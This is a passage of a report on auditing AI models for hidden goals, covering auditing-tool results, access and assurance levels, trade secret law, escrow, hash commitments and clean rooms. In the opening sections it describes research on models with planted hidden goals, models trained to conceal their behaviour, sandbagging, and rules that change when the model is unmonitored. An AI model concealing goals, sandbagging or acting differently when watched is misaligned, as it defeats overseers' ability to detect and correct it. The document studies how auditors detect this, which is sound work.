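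With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which needed the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, including some that made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Those messages exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise, because it kept inventing users who said they worked for Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

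The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour. One tool altered a model's activations to push it towards honesty. This often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

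*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the value of white-box tools depends on the fault. In its tests on medical models with planted biases, all three white-box tools helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but one of them lowered the agent's recovery of an age bias by 0.21.

In theory, extra evidence can't make a verdict worse, because an ideal auditor can ignore it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this and also limit how much extra evidence can help. Their auditor tries to predict a model's decision *Y* on a new input *X*. It already has a record *D* of past decisions and the model's own explanation *V*. Evidence from inside the model, *W*, improves the best possible accuracy by an amount that satisfies

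0 ≤ gain ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

*I*, the conditional mutual information, measures how much *W* reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the model's explanation states the whole rule, *I* is zero and looking inside the model adds nothing. The auditing agents that did worse with white-box tools therefore lacked the skill to tell useful evidence from noise.

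Zhong and colleagues tested this with 720 small models that followed hidden rules. In one scenario, a model decided whether to break a safety policy, and its hidden rule might depend on whether anyone was monitoring it. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false one. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the decision. Several other popular tools did not reliably help.

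A model with a hidden goal probably belongs with those that give false explanations, so this experiment supports the insurer's wish to look inside the model. But the gain was small, even though the conditions were favourable. The rules involved at most four facts, and the auditor knew there was a rule to find. The experiment also used the tools available at the time and particular AI systems as auditors. Better auditors may get more out of the same access, so access that goes unused today could still be worth negotiating for.

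### Three levels of access

Audit agreements need to state what the auditor will receive. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | The model | Information about it | Time | What the auditor could claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including ones without safety training or filters, with their written-out reasoning | The developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the filters work | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance that it found no obvious weaknesses |
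| AL2 | Word probabilities, retraining on the auditor's own data, and the filters' responses | Detailed methods behind internal tests, and settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | More reliable findings about what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold under attack |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, retraining towards any objective the auditor chooses, and direct tests of the filters | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and a check on the developer's own results |

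Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 for a model whose release depends on the outcome of the audit. They match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They read the code as requiring at least AL1. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a closed model. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had little time, a week or less.

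Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it closer to white-box. This difference matters because the UK team's results changed when it could retrain the models. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for "audit cards", a standard format for reporting such details.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's verdict deserves. That depends on what access the auditor received, but also on how long the audit lasts, how independent the auditor is, and how far the audit checks the company as a whole. The costs are their own very rough estimates.

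| Level | Length and cost | Access | Example of a verdict | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries, numerical scores behind the outputs, and some internal information about one system | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
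| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal documents, and interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and the right to examine any system or decision | The auditor can see all major training runs, and none above an agreed size went undisclosed | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
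| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, data and hardware by several independent teams, with little notice | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The most demanding level draws on the verification of arms control treaties. They suggest an AI agreement between the United States and China might one day need it.

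The levels make it easier to see when a verdict claims too much. An auditor who spent three weeks querying a model can report finding no sign of a dangerous ability, but cannot rule out that the company has a more dangerous system it has not disclosed. However, the scheme does not give an error rate for any level, and even generous access does not guarantee a sound verdict. The UK team had the weights of five models and still misjudged four of them in the first phase.

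The higher levels are also designed mainly to catch a company that deceives its auditor. But the model itself conceals a hidden goal, possibly even from its developer, so an honest company could give its auditor full access and both could still miss the goal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could be wrong because of unknown weaknesses in the best current methods for aligning models.

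The insurer should therefore ask what the auditor saw, how its methods performed on models with planted secrets, and how many models without planted secrets it wrongly flagged. An auditor can run this test on openly available models, as the UK team did, without seeing any of the developer's confidential information.

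## What do trade secret and patent law protect when a model is shown to outsiders?

An auditor evaluating a developer's unreleased model usually has to see information that competitors would also want. Technology companies regularly share such information with suppliers, investors and consultants, relying mainly on trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, and sometimes on patents, to protect it.

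### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for information to be a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of material. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination can qualify even if each part is public, so a training recipe assembled from published techniques can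 be a trade secret.

The weights of a closed model easily meet both definitions, while weights that a developer has released publicly do not. Bad test results are harder to classify. Suppose the insurer's auditor finds that a model lied in 3% of trials. That figure would hardly help a rival build anything, and The National Law Review notes that unflattering information without competitive value might not be a trade secret in the US. The developer would have a better argument in the EU. Under the directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. In either place, the developer can require the auditor by contract to keep the figure confidential.

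### Showing a secret without losing it

A company can show a trade secret to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection, because neither definition requires that nobody else know the information. Disclosing it to an auditor who has signed such an agreement does not make it generally known, and the agreement helps show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes audits as a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure, and trade secret law allows this. A developer that refuses such an audit can reasonably cite the risk of a leak, but not the loss of trade secret protection.

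The contract binds only those who sign it, but trade secret law can also bind others. If an auditor breaks the agreement and passes a secret to a rival developer, a rival that uses the secret also breaks the law if it knew or had reason to know where the secret came from. Under US law, a company that receives a secret by mistake may not go on to use it if it learns of the mistake before it has materially changed its position.

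Neither text lists the measures that count as reasonable, because they depend on the circumstances. In an audit they would probably include a list of named people, confidentiality markings on documents, controlled computers, a log of who opened what, and a duty to return or delete everything afterward. A developer that neglected these measures could weaken its trade secret claim against everyone, not only that auditor. Some restrictions that look like obstruction therefore have a legal purpose. But the law requires only reasonable care, which doesn't justify restrictions that stop the auditor from testing the claim under audit at all.

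### What a rival may lawfully work out

Trade secret law does not give a developer ownership of an idea. In the US, "improper means" of getting a secret include theft, bribery and inducing someone to break a promise of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. The European Union's directive also allows both, and its preamble says the rules should not create an exclusive right. Such a right would resemble a patent with no expiry date and no requirement to disclose the invention. A competitor that finds the same training method through its own experiments can use it, even if an auditor has already seen the original.

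This freedom makes leaks hard to prove. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* describes how Comet Technologies won $40 million from XP Power, but a US appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury was wrongly told that XP had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully or reverse-engineered. A developer suing over a leak therefore cannot expect the defendant to have to prove this. Frontier developers work on many of the same problems, so a rival may well have records showing how it could have reached the result independently.

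Auditing a model is close to reverse engineering, since an auditor who searches its activations for a hidden goal is trying to work out how the model functions. The EU directive lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess unless they have a valid duty not to, and a contract can create that duty. A developer that copied a standard ban on reverse engineering into an audit contract would therefore forbid much of the audit. The contract should instead allow any analysis that helps the auditor reach a verdict and forbid using what it reveals for any other purpose.

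### What auditors remember and where they work next

Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember without consulting the documents. Companies that receive many outside ideas favor these clauses because they cannot police what their engineers remember. A developer should refuse one in an audit, because the most valuable thing an auditor learns may be a single fact that is easy to remember. But an auditor would struggle to take on other clients if it promised never to use anything it learned in an audit.

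The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western US, explains that facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets but that personal skills, talents and abilities cannot. The EU directive similarly leaves employees free to use skills they acquired honestly in their normal work. By the same reasoning, an auditor who got better at spotting evasive answers while working at Anthropic could use that skill at Google, but could not tell Google how Anthropic had mixed its training data. Other knowledge is harder to classify as either a secret or a skill. An auditor who has watched one developer's monitoring method fail will probably not recommend it to the next, and it would be hard to prove why.

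Employers have sometimes asked courts to stop such a person from working for a rival. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), available online from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for 1995. He accepted a job at Quaker, whose sports drink Gatorade competed with one of PepsiCo's. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, but Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) notes that he had not signed a non-compete agreement.

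PepsiCo won a court order against Redmond without having to show that he had told Quaker anything. The trial court barred him from starting the job until the end of May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that he could not make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player joins the opposing team with the playbook just before the big game. Redmond had also misled his bosses about the job offer, so the trial judge did not trust his promises.

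Even under this ruling, an employer could not block a move merely because the employee was joining a competitor. The appeals court distinguished two earlier cases in which employers had shown only that skilled people were taking their skills elsewhere. The federal statute is stricter. It bars judges from stopping someone from taking a job, and any conditions they place on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". PepsiCo won under an Illinois statute, so the outcome can depend on the state. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to compete.

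A developer therefore cannot count on a court to stop an auditor from joining a rival. It could instead ask the auditing organisation to keep anyone who saw its training recipe off audits of other developers for a time. The order against Redmond lasted less than six months, and much of what he knew about 1995 went out of date in about that time. Details of a training recipe may also lose much of their value within months. Longer exclusions would hurt everyone, because few people can do this work.

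### When an auditor finds wrongdoing

A confidentiality agreement could also discourage an auditor from reporting a crime. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code reduces this danger by making individuals immune from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal. A company must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer them to a policy that does. It cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from anyone it fails to notify.

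The immunity has limits that matter for AI audits:

- It applies only to suspected violations of law, and a developer may break no law by releasing a model that an auditor considers dangerous.
- The provision names only federal, state and local officials, so it probably would not protect an auditor who gave METR's unredacted assessment to the British parliamentary committee that asked for it.
- It shields people from claims under trade secret law, but does not mention claims for breach of contract.
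- It does not excuse anyone who broke into a computer system to get the information.

European law protects more disclosures. Courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The directive does not require the person to go to an official, or the misconduct to be illegal. An auditor who told a newspaper that a developer had faked its safety tests could use this defence, but a court would still have to decide whether the disclosure served the public interest.

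The directive also treats acquiring a trade secret during a legally required audit as lawful, but the auditor must still respect any duty of confidentiality attached to the information. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) call for the US government to mandate AI audits and oversee the auditors. Under such a mandate, access would no longer depend on the developer's consent, but the auditor could still leak trade secrets.

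### Why a patent answers Arrow's paradox

The owner of a trade secret tries to control who learns an idea, while the owner of a patent can let everyone learn it and still control who uses it. To get a patent, the inventor publishes a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, the state grants a right to stop others from making, using or selling it, generally for 20 years from the filing date.

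If the inventor in the earlier example holds a patent and can afford to enforce it, the investor still learns the idea but has to buy the right to use it. The inventor can then show him everything. Consistent with this, Dushnitsky and Shaver found that corporations were more likely to invest in start-ups in their own industry where legal protection was strong.

| | Confidentiality agreement | Trade secret law | Patent |
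|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The parties who signed | Anyone who gets the secret improperly, or has reason to know that it came from a breach | Everyone in the country that granted it |
| May a rival use the idea if it works it out alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long it lasts | As long as the contract provides | As long as the information stays secret | Generally 20 years from filing |
| What the public learns | Nothing | Nothing | How the invention works |

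Inventors usually file for a patent before they pitch an idea to investors. In the US they can start with a provisional application, which secures an early filing date and gives them twelve months to file a full one. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. An inventor can therefore show the idea to investors while the application is still confidential, and withdraw it before publication if she decides to keep the idea secret. In 2017, Google likewise filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, shortly before its researchers published it.

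Under US law, an inventor has one year after first selling an invention to apply for a patent, even if the buyer agrees to keep it secret. Helsinn, a Swiss drug company, agreed in 2001 to supply an anti-nausea drug to a distributor, which promised to keep the dose confidential. Helsinn applied for a patent covering that dose almost two years later, and sued Teva when it wanted to sell a generic version. In *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Helsinn, holding that a confidential sale starts the one-year period. The distributor's promise would have helped Helsinn protect the dose as a trade secret, but it did not extend the deadline for a patent application.

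An audit alone should not start that clock, since the auditor inspects the model and does not buy it. Selling a business customer early access to an unreleased model might start it, even under a strict confidentiality agreement, so a developer that wants to patent something in the model should file before making such a deal.

Developers patent some methods but mostly keep weights and training recipes secret. Weights are a long list of numbers, and US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas or mathematical formulas. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine-learning techniques to a new field. Even if a developer could patent its weights, it would have to publish them, and a rival could retrain the model slightly to get different numbers.

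A training recipe is a better candidate for a patent, but the developer would still give up too much secrecy for too little protection. Every competitor could learn the method from the published patent, including those in countries where the patent had no force. A rival could then use the method inside its own data centre, where the patent owner would struggle to detect it. The patent might also take years to be granted, and by then the developer would probably have moved on to another recipe.

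A patent would not help the insurer much. It describes a method, but the insurer wants to know whether a particular finished model has a hidden goal. The evidence is in the weights, logs and test results, which the developer would still keep secret.

### The lawsuits over departing staff

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies sue over trade secrets because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other intellectual property rights in their technology. The cases show how much companies worry about what departing staff take with them, but have not yet shown that the worry is justified.

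xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI revised its complaint, and she dismissed it again on 15 June without leave to revise it further. She reasoned that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. xAI has also sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. Li denied wrongdoing, Konduparty (2026) reported in June.

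A larger dispute, between Apple and OpenAI, is about consumer hardware, not models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, and later alleged that at least 11 more had kept or used Apple's information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It alleges that Apple obtained OpenAI's device plans by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI, and says that 400 people have left Apple to join OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Each company denies the other's claims. Apple also says that OpenAI has been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

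None of these suits is against an auditor. An audit might expose some of a developer's secrets to a handful of people for a few weeks, while hundreds of employees who know far more can leave for a rival. A developer that accepts the risk of employees leaving needs a specific reason to treat the risk of an audit as intolerable. One possible reason is that an auditor may work for several competitors in a single year, while an employee usually leaves only once.

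### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

A developer that learns of a planned leak can ask a court to forbid it. More often it will find out afterwards, when a court can order a rival to stop using the secret but cannot undo the disclosure. The EU directive reflects this difference between use and disclosure. While a case is under way, a court may let the defendant keep using an alleged secret if the defendant deposits money to cover the owner's losses, but may not allow disclosure on those terms.

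In the US, a court can award the owner's losses plus any further profit that the leaker made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the leak was wilful and malicious, it can add up to twice that amount, which triples the total. The owner has three years to sue from the time when it discovered the leak or should have done. Whether the prospect of such an award deters an auditor depends on two other things: the chance of being caught and the money available to pay. On money alone, a deliberate leak is unprofitable if

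*G* < *p* × min(*A*, *W*)

Here *G* is what the leaker would gain, *p* is the probability that the developer traces the leak and proves it, *A* is the court's award, and *W* is the most the leaker can pay.

Suppose a leaked training recipe costs a developer $1 billion, a court triples the damages to $3 billion, and the developer can prove one leak in four. A company that could pay in full would expect to lose $750 million by leaking. A non-profit auditor with $6 million would expect to lose only $1.5 million, because it cannot pay more than it has, and doubling the award would not change that. If the developer won, it would recover less than 1% of its loss.

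The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to pay damages. Under US law, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit anyone but its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to ten years in prison, or up to fifteen if they mean to help a foreign government. These penalties do not apply to an auditor who loses a laptop or unknowingly carries an idea from one client to the next. A rich competitor that knowingly used a leaked secret could have to pay large damages, but the developer would have to prove what the competitor knew, and xAI's case against OpenAI failed before trial.

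A developer can raise *p* by showing each secret to fewer people and recording who saw it. It could raise *W* by requiring the auditor to carry liability insurance or by hiring only large firms, but either condition could exclude the small non-profits that now do much of this work.

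## Can a neutral party hold the model in escrow?

A developer that cannot count on damages after a leak has good reason to limit who sees the secret. One way to do this is escrow, in which the owner deposits an asset with a neutral party, who releases or tests it only under agreed conditions. Software vendors and patent applicants already use escrow, and their contracts and rules show what a neutral holder could do for an AI model.

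### How software escrow works

A business that licenses software usually gets a program it can run, but not the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. The vendor treats the source code as a trade secret, but without it the business cannot fix the program if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. As a compromise, the vendor deposits a copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the business only if one of those things happens.

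Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) published a standard agreement of this kind among its papers on a contract for the state police's video gaming software. The agent is Iron Mountain, a storage company, and the agreement works like this:

1. The vendor deposits the code, a description of it and any keys needed to decrypt it.
2. The agent checks by eye that the deposit matches the description. It has no duty to check that the code is complete or works, unless someone orders a test.
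3. The customer can request the code if the vendor goes bankrupt, ceases to operate, or breaches its contract so badly that the customer has to take over the work.
4. The agent notifies the vendor within five business days, and the vendor then has 20 business days to object. If it does not, the agent releases the code. The customer must keep it confidential and may use it only to go on receiving what the original contract promised.
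5. If the vendor objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree, the vendor withdraws its objection, or an arbitrator or court decides.

Even an uncontested release can therefore take five weeks, and the agent never judges who is right.

Many deposits would be of little use without testing. According to Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ*, more than 76% of the deposits sent for analysis were incomplete, and 92% of those examined needed more input from the developer before anyone could turn the code into a working program. Iron Mountain sells these tests, and customers may order them mainly for deposits they distrust, so the rates for all deposits could be lower.

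The tests range from listing the files to running the rebuilt program. The prices come from the Louisiana agreement, and the last column lists the suggested nearest equivalent for an AI model.

| Test | What the agent does with software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| File list ($2,750) | Checks that the files are readable, lists them and scans for viruses | Check that the weight files open |
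| Level 1, inventory ($5,250 or more) | Looks for build instructions and lists the tools needed | Check for the code and settings needed to run the model |
| Level 2, compile (price by quotation) | Rebuilds the program from its source code | Load the weights and get the model to answer |
| Level 3, comparison (price by quotation) | Compares the rebuilt program with the one the customer uses | Compare the deposited weights with those in use |
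| Level 4, full usability (price by quotation) | Installs the program and runs agreed tests on it | Run an auditor's tests |

Rebuilding a model from its source would mean training it again, which would produce different weights, so a model escrow would have to start from the finished weights. Only a Level 4 test would reveal much about how the model behaves.

The location of the test also matters. Escode, an escrow company, offers rebuilds either in the software owner's environment or in a clean one it creates. An owner using its own environment could supply a missing part without anyone noticing that the deposit lacked it.

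### What happens in a bankruptcy

Access to the code would not help a customer who had lost the right to use it. In 1985 a US appeals court held that when a bankrupt company rejected a licence (stopped honouring it), the customer lost its rights to the technology. Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code (Meisler, Esteves and colleagues, 2018, *Trademarks & Section 365(n)*).

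The statute, reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), lets the customer keep its rights for the rest of the licence if it continues to pay royalties. The protection covers any agreement "supplementary to" the licence, and the trustee running the bankrupt company may not stop the customer from getting the technology from "another entity", such as an escrow agent. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, a guide for Virginia's state agencies, therefore recommends that an escrow agreement state that it is supplementary to the licence, as the Louisiana one does. The guide also warns that section 365(n) does not preserve a right to maintenance and support.

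The section protects licensees, so it might not help an auditor or insurer that has no licence to use the model. A developer could license the auditor to test the deposited copy, but a court might not treat such a narrow right the same way.

### Depositing what words cannot describe

Patent law uses deposits for a different reason. WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* explains that a written description cannot disclose an invention that involves a microorganism, so the inventor deposits a sample with a specialised institution. Under the 1977 treaty, a single deposit with a recognised authority counts in every member state that allows or requires deposits. The treaty had 92 members in January 2026.

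The treaty's regulations, published by WIPO, are stricter than the software contract. The depositor promises not to withdraw the sample, and the authority must keep it for at least 30 years. The authority may not tell anyone that it has the sample unless they are entitled to receive one. It tests whether the organism is still alive, but the regulations do not require it to test whether the organism does what the patent claims.

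WIPO's *Furnishing of Samples of Deposited Biological Material* (2023) sets out who can get a sample:

| Who may ask | Condition | Samples in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent office | It needs the sample for a patent procedure | 87 |
| The depositor, or anyone the depositor authorises | The depositor's consent | 1,377 |
| Anyone else entitled under patent law | Normally, a patent office certifies the right | 287 |

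In many countries, third parties can request a sample once the patent office has published the application. In the United States, they generally have to wait until it grants the patent. Many countries make recipients promise not to pass the organism on, or to use it only for experiments. The authority also tells the depositor who received each sample.

Some countries let a patent applicant restrict samples to an independent expert, typically until the office grants the patent. A competitor then has to rely on the expert's examination, much as an insurer relies on an auditor's, and does not receive a culture it could multiply.

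Model weights are like microorganisms in that no description can replace them, not even a complete account of how the model was trained. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights or a sample of the microorganism can also make more.

But a patent applicant can safely let strangers have samples because the patent will restrict how they use them. A developer that relies on secrecy has no such protection, and it probably could not use a deposit to get a patent either. BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2403*, an annotated copy of part of the US patent manual, shows that the patent office does not expect to accept deposits of material that cannot replicate itself, although applicants may argue for an exception. The treaty is therefore more useful to developers as an example of good rules for a neutral holder than as a way to deposit weights.

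### Putting the weights in escrow

No frontier developer appears to have placed a model with a neutral holder for an audit, even as a pilot. The nearest public commitment is Anthropic's promise to keep its own weights. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes its November 2025 pledge to preserve every publicly released model for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". That pledge does not extend past the company's closure, when a business that depends on a model would most need escrow.

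Even then, the weights alone might not keep the business running. Customers of online software face a similar problem, because they have never run the software themselves. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) therefore has the vendor deposit the passwords to its cloud accounts as well as its code, and the customer can take over the accounts if the cloud company agrees. A frontier model needs far more computing power than most software and often runs on systems the developer has customised, so a small customer with a copy of the weights might have nowhere to run the model.

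For an audit, the main benefit of escrow is that it preserves a fixed version of the model. If a model caused harm a year after its release, investigators could test the version that was in use at the time, even if the developer had since replaced it. But the insurer can't learn from sealed weights whether the model has a hidden goal. Someone has to open the deposit and test the model, which means revealing it to the tester.

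Depositing the model also creates a second copy that thieves could steal. If the developer and the holder each had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 4%. A holder that served several developers would be an even more attractive target.

Ordinary escrow terms would do little to compensate the developer for a leak. The Louisiana agreement limits the agent's liability to one year's fees, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The basic annual fees are $2,000, so a developer that spent $50 million training a model could recover about 0.004% of that if the agent leaked it through ordinary carelessness.

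Encryption could reduce the risk of theft. The developer could encrypt the model and split the key into three parts, any two of which would decrypt it. The developer would keep one part and give the others to the escrow holder and a law firm. A thief who broke into the holder's systems would get only unreadable files and one part of the key. If the developer went bankrupt, the holder and the law firm could still decrypt the model. However, encryption protects the model only while it is in storage, because anyone who wants to test it has to decrypt it.

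### Checking the version with a hash commitment

A developer can also commit to one version of a model without giving anyone a copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Let *W* be the file of weights that the auditor tests, and *H* the hash function.

1. At the audit, the auditor calculates *c* = *H*(*W*) from the file under test, and the developer publishes *c*.
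2. Six months later, an inspector calculates *H*(*W*′) from the file *W*′ that the developer is using to serve customers.
3. If *H*(*W*′) = *c*, the two files are the same for all practical purposes. If the fingerprints differ, something has changed, even if it is only one number among billions.

Nobody knows a way to recover the weights from *c*, so publishing *c* reveals nothing useful about them. To cheat, a developer would need two working models with the same fingerprint, a safe one for the audit and a profitable one for customers. Finding any two files with matching fingerprints by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

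A much easier way to cheat would be to show the inspector the audited file while another model answers customers. The inspector therefore has to trace real requests to the file or rely on secure hardware to confirm which model is running. A neutral party with a deposited copy could also ask that copy and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. Large differences would be suspicious, but matching answers would not rule out that some customers were getting a different model.

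The fingerprint also covers only the files that go into it. A developer could leave the weights alone but weaken the filters around them or rewrite the model's standing instructions, so it should publish fingerprints of those too. Some harmless changes, such as storing the weights in a more compact number format, alter the fingerprint, so a mismatch means that the auditor needs to look again, not that the model has become unsafe. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a changed fingerprint would be an easy trigger for this.

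### Keeping the evidence

A developer may be more willing to deposit training logs, test results and the auditor's notes than the weights. If an insurer later received a large claim, an investigator could use these records, which nobody had been able to edit, to check what the developer knew when it released the model. The contract could also set a date for opening the files, by which time the commercial details might be out of date, or allow only a regulator to read them.

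Standard software escrow terms would protect this evidence poorly. Under the Louisiana agreement, the vendor and the customer can jointly remove material. The agent can also end the agreement after the first year with 60 days' notice, and it then erases electronic deposits unless the two sides give it joint instructions. A developer and an auditor who had both missed a serious fault might both want the records erased. The Budapest rule against withdrawal would suit an audit better, with the auditor rather than the developer choosing what to deposit.

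Hash commitments can protect evidence too, but a rival may be able to guess what a short file contains. A failure rate given to a tenth of a percent has only 1,001 possible values, so a rival could hash all of them and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number only with the result.

A fingerprint proves that a file has not changed, but not that anyone still has it. *Proof of retention*, a forum post about retired models, suggests that developers regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold the file matching a registered fingerprint. The post calls this "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies. It is safer against theft, but a developer could stop publishing proofs and delete the file, whereas a neutral holder would still have its copy. A developer could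 also register and keep a file full of zeros, as the post acknowledges, so an auditor has to confirm that the original file is a real model.

### Letting the neutral party run the tests

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a more active role for the neutral party. It would see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what that side needs to know. To check a hiring model for bias, for example, the developer could deposit the weights and the auditor 10,000 invented job applications. The neutral party would run the model on the applications and report the difference in recommendation rates between two groups. The auditor would never see the weights, and the developer could not train the model on the applications because it would never see them.

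This protects both sides' secrets from each other, which neither a sealed deposit nor a fingerprint does. It works well for tests that the auditor can write in advance. The insurer's question about a hidden goal is harder to answer this way, because the auditor has to choose each test based on the previous answers. The UK team's best technique for exposing sandbagging models, for instance, required retraining them. If the neutral party passed every answer back to the auditor, the auditor would learn much more about the model. If the neutral party ran the investigation itself, it would need an auditor's skills, and the insurer would again depend on the judgment of one organisation that had seen everything.

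The neutral party also has to stay neutral. If the developer chose and paid it, it would have the same reason to go easy on the developer as any auditor who depends on repeat business. Under Escrow London's template, whoever orders a test pays for it, unless the deposit is found to be incomplete or inaccurate, in which case the vendor pays. An insurer could order tests of a model on similar terms, which would give the developer a reason to deposit everything the first time.

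Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist, because they would have to give up some control over the evaluation. Audits are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can decline the audit. An insurer has more leverage than most auditors, because it can refuse to cover businesses that use the model.

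## What can clean rooms and court-ordered code inspections offer an audit?

A clean room divides the work that a neutral party would do alone between two groups of people. One group sees the secret, and the other acts on the result. Engineers, merging companies and courts each use a version of this arrangement. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened a permanent inspection centre in England for a similar purpose.

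### Making a copy without copying

When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, rivals could buy most of the parts from the same suppliers. The main exception was the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and connects its software to its hardware. IBM had printed the code in a technical manual, so anyone could read it, but copyright law stopped rivals from using it. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies, a software company, began selling a compatible BIOS. Its engineers had used clean-room design, which usually has three steps:

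1. One team studies the original product and writes a specification of what it does.
2. A lawyer checks that the specification contains none of the protected code.
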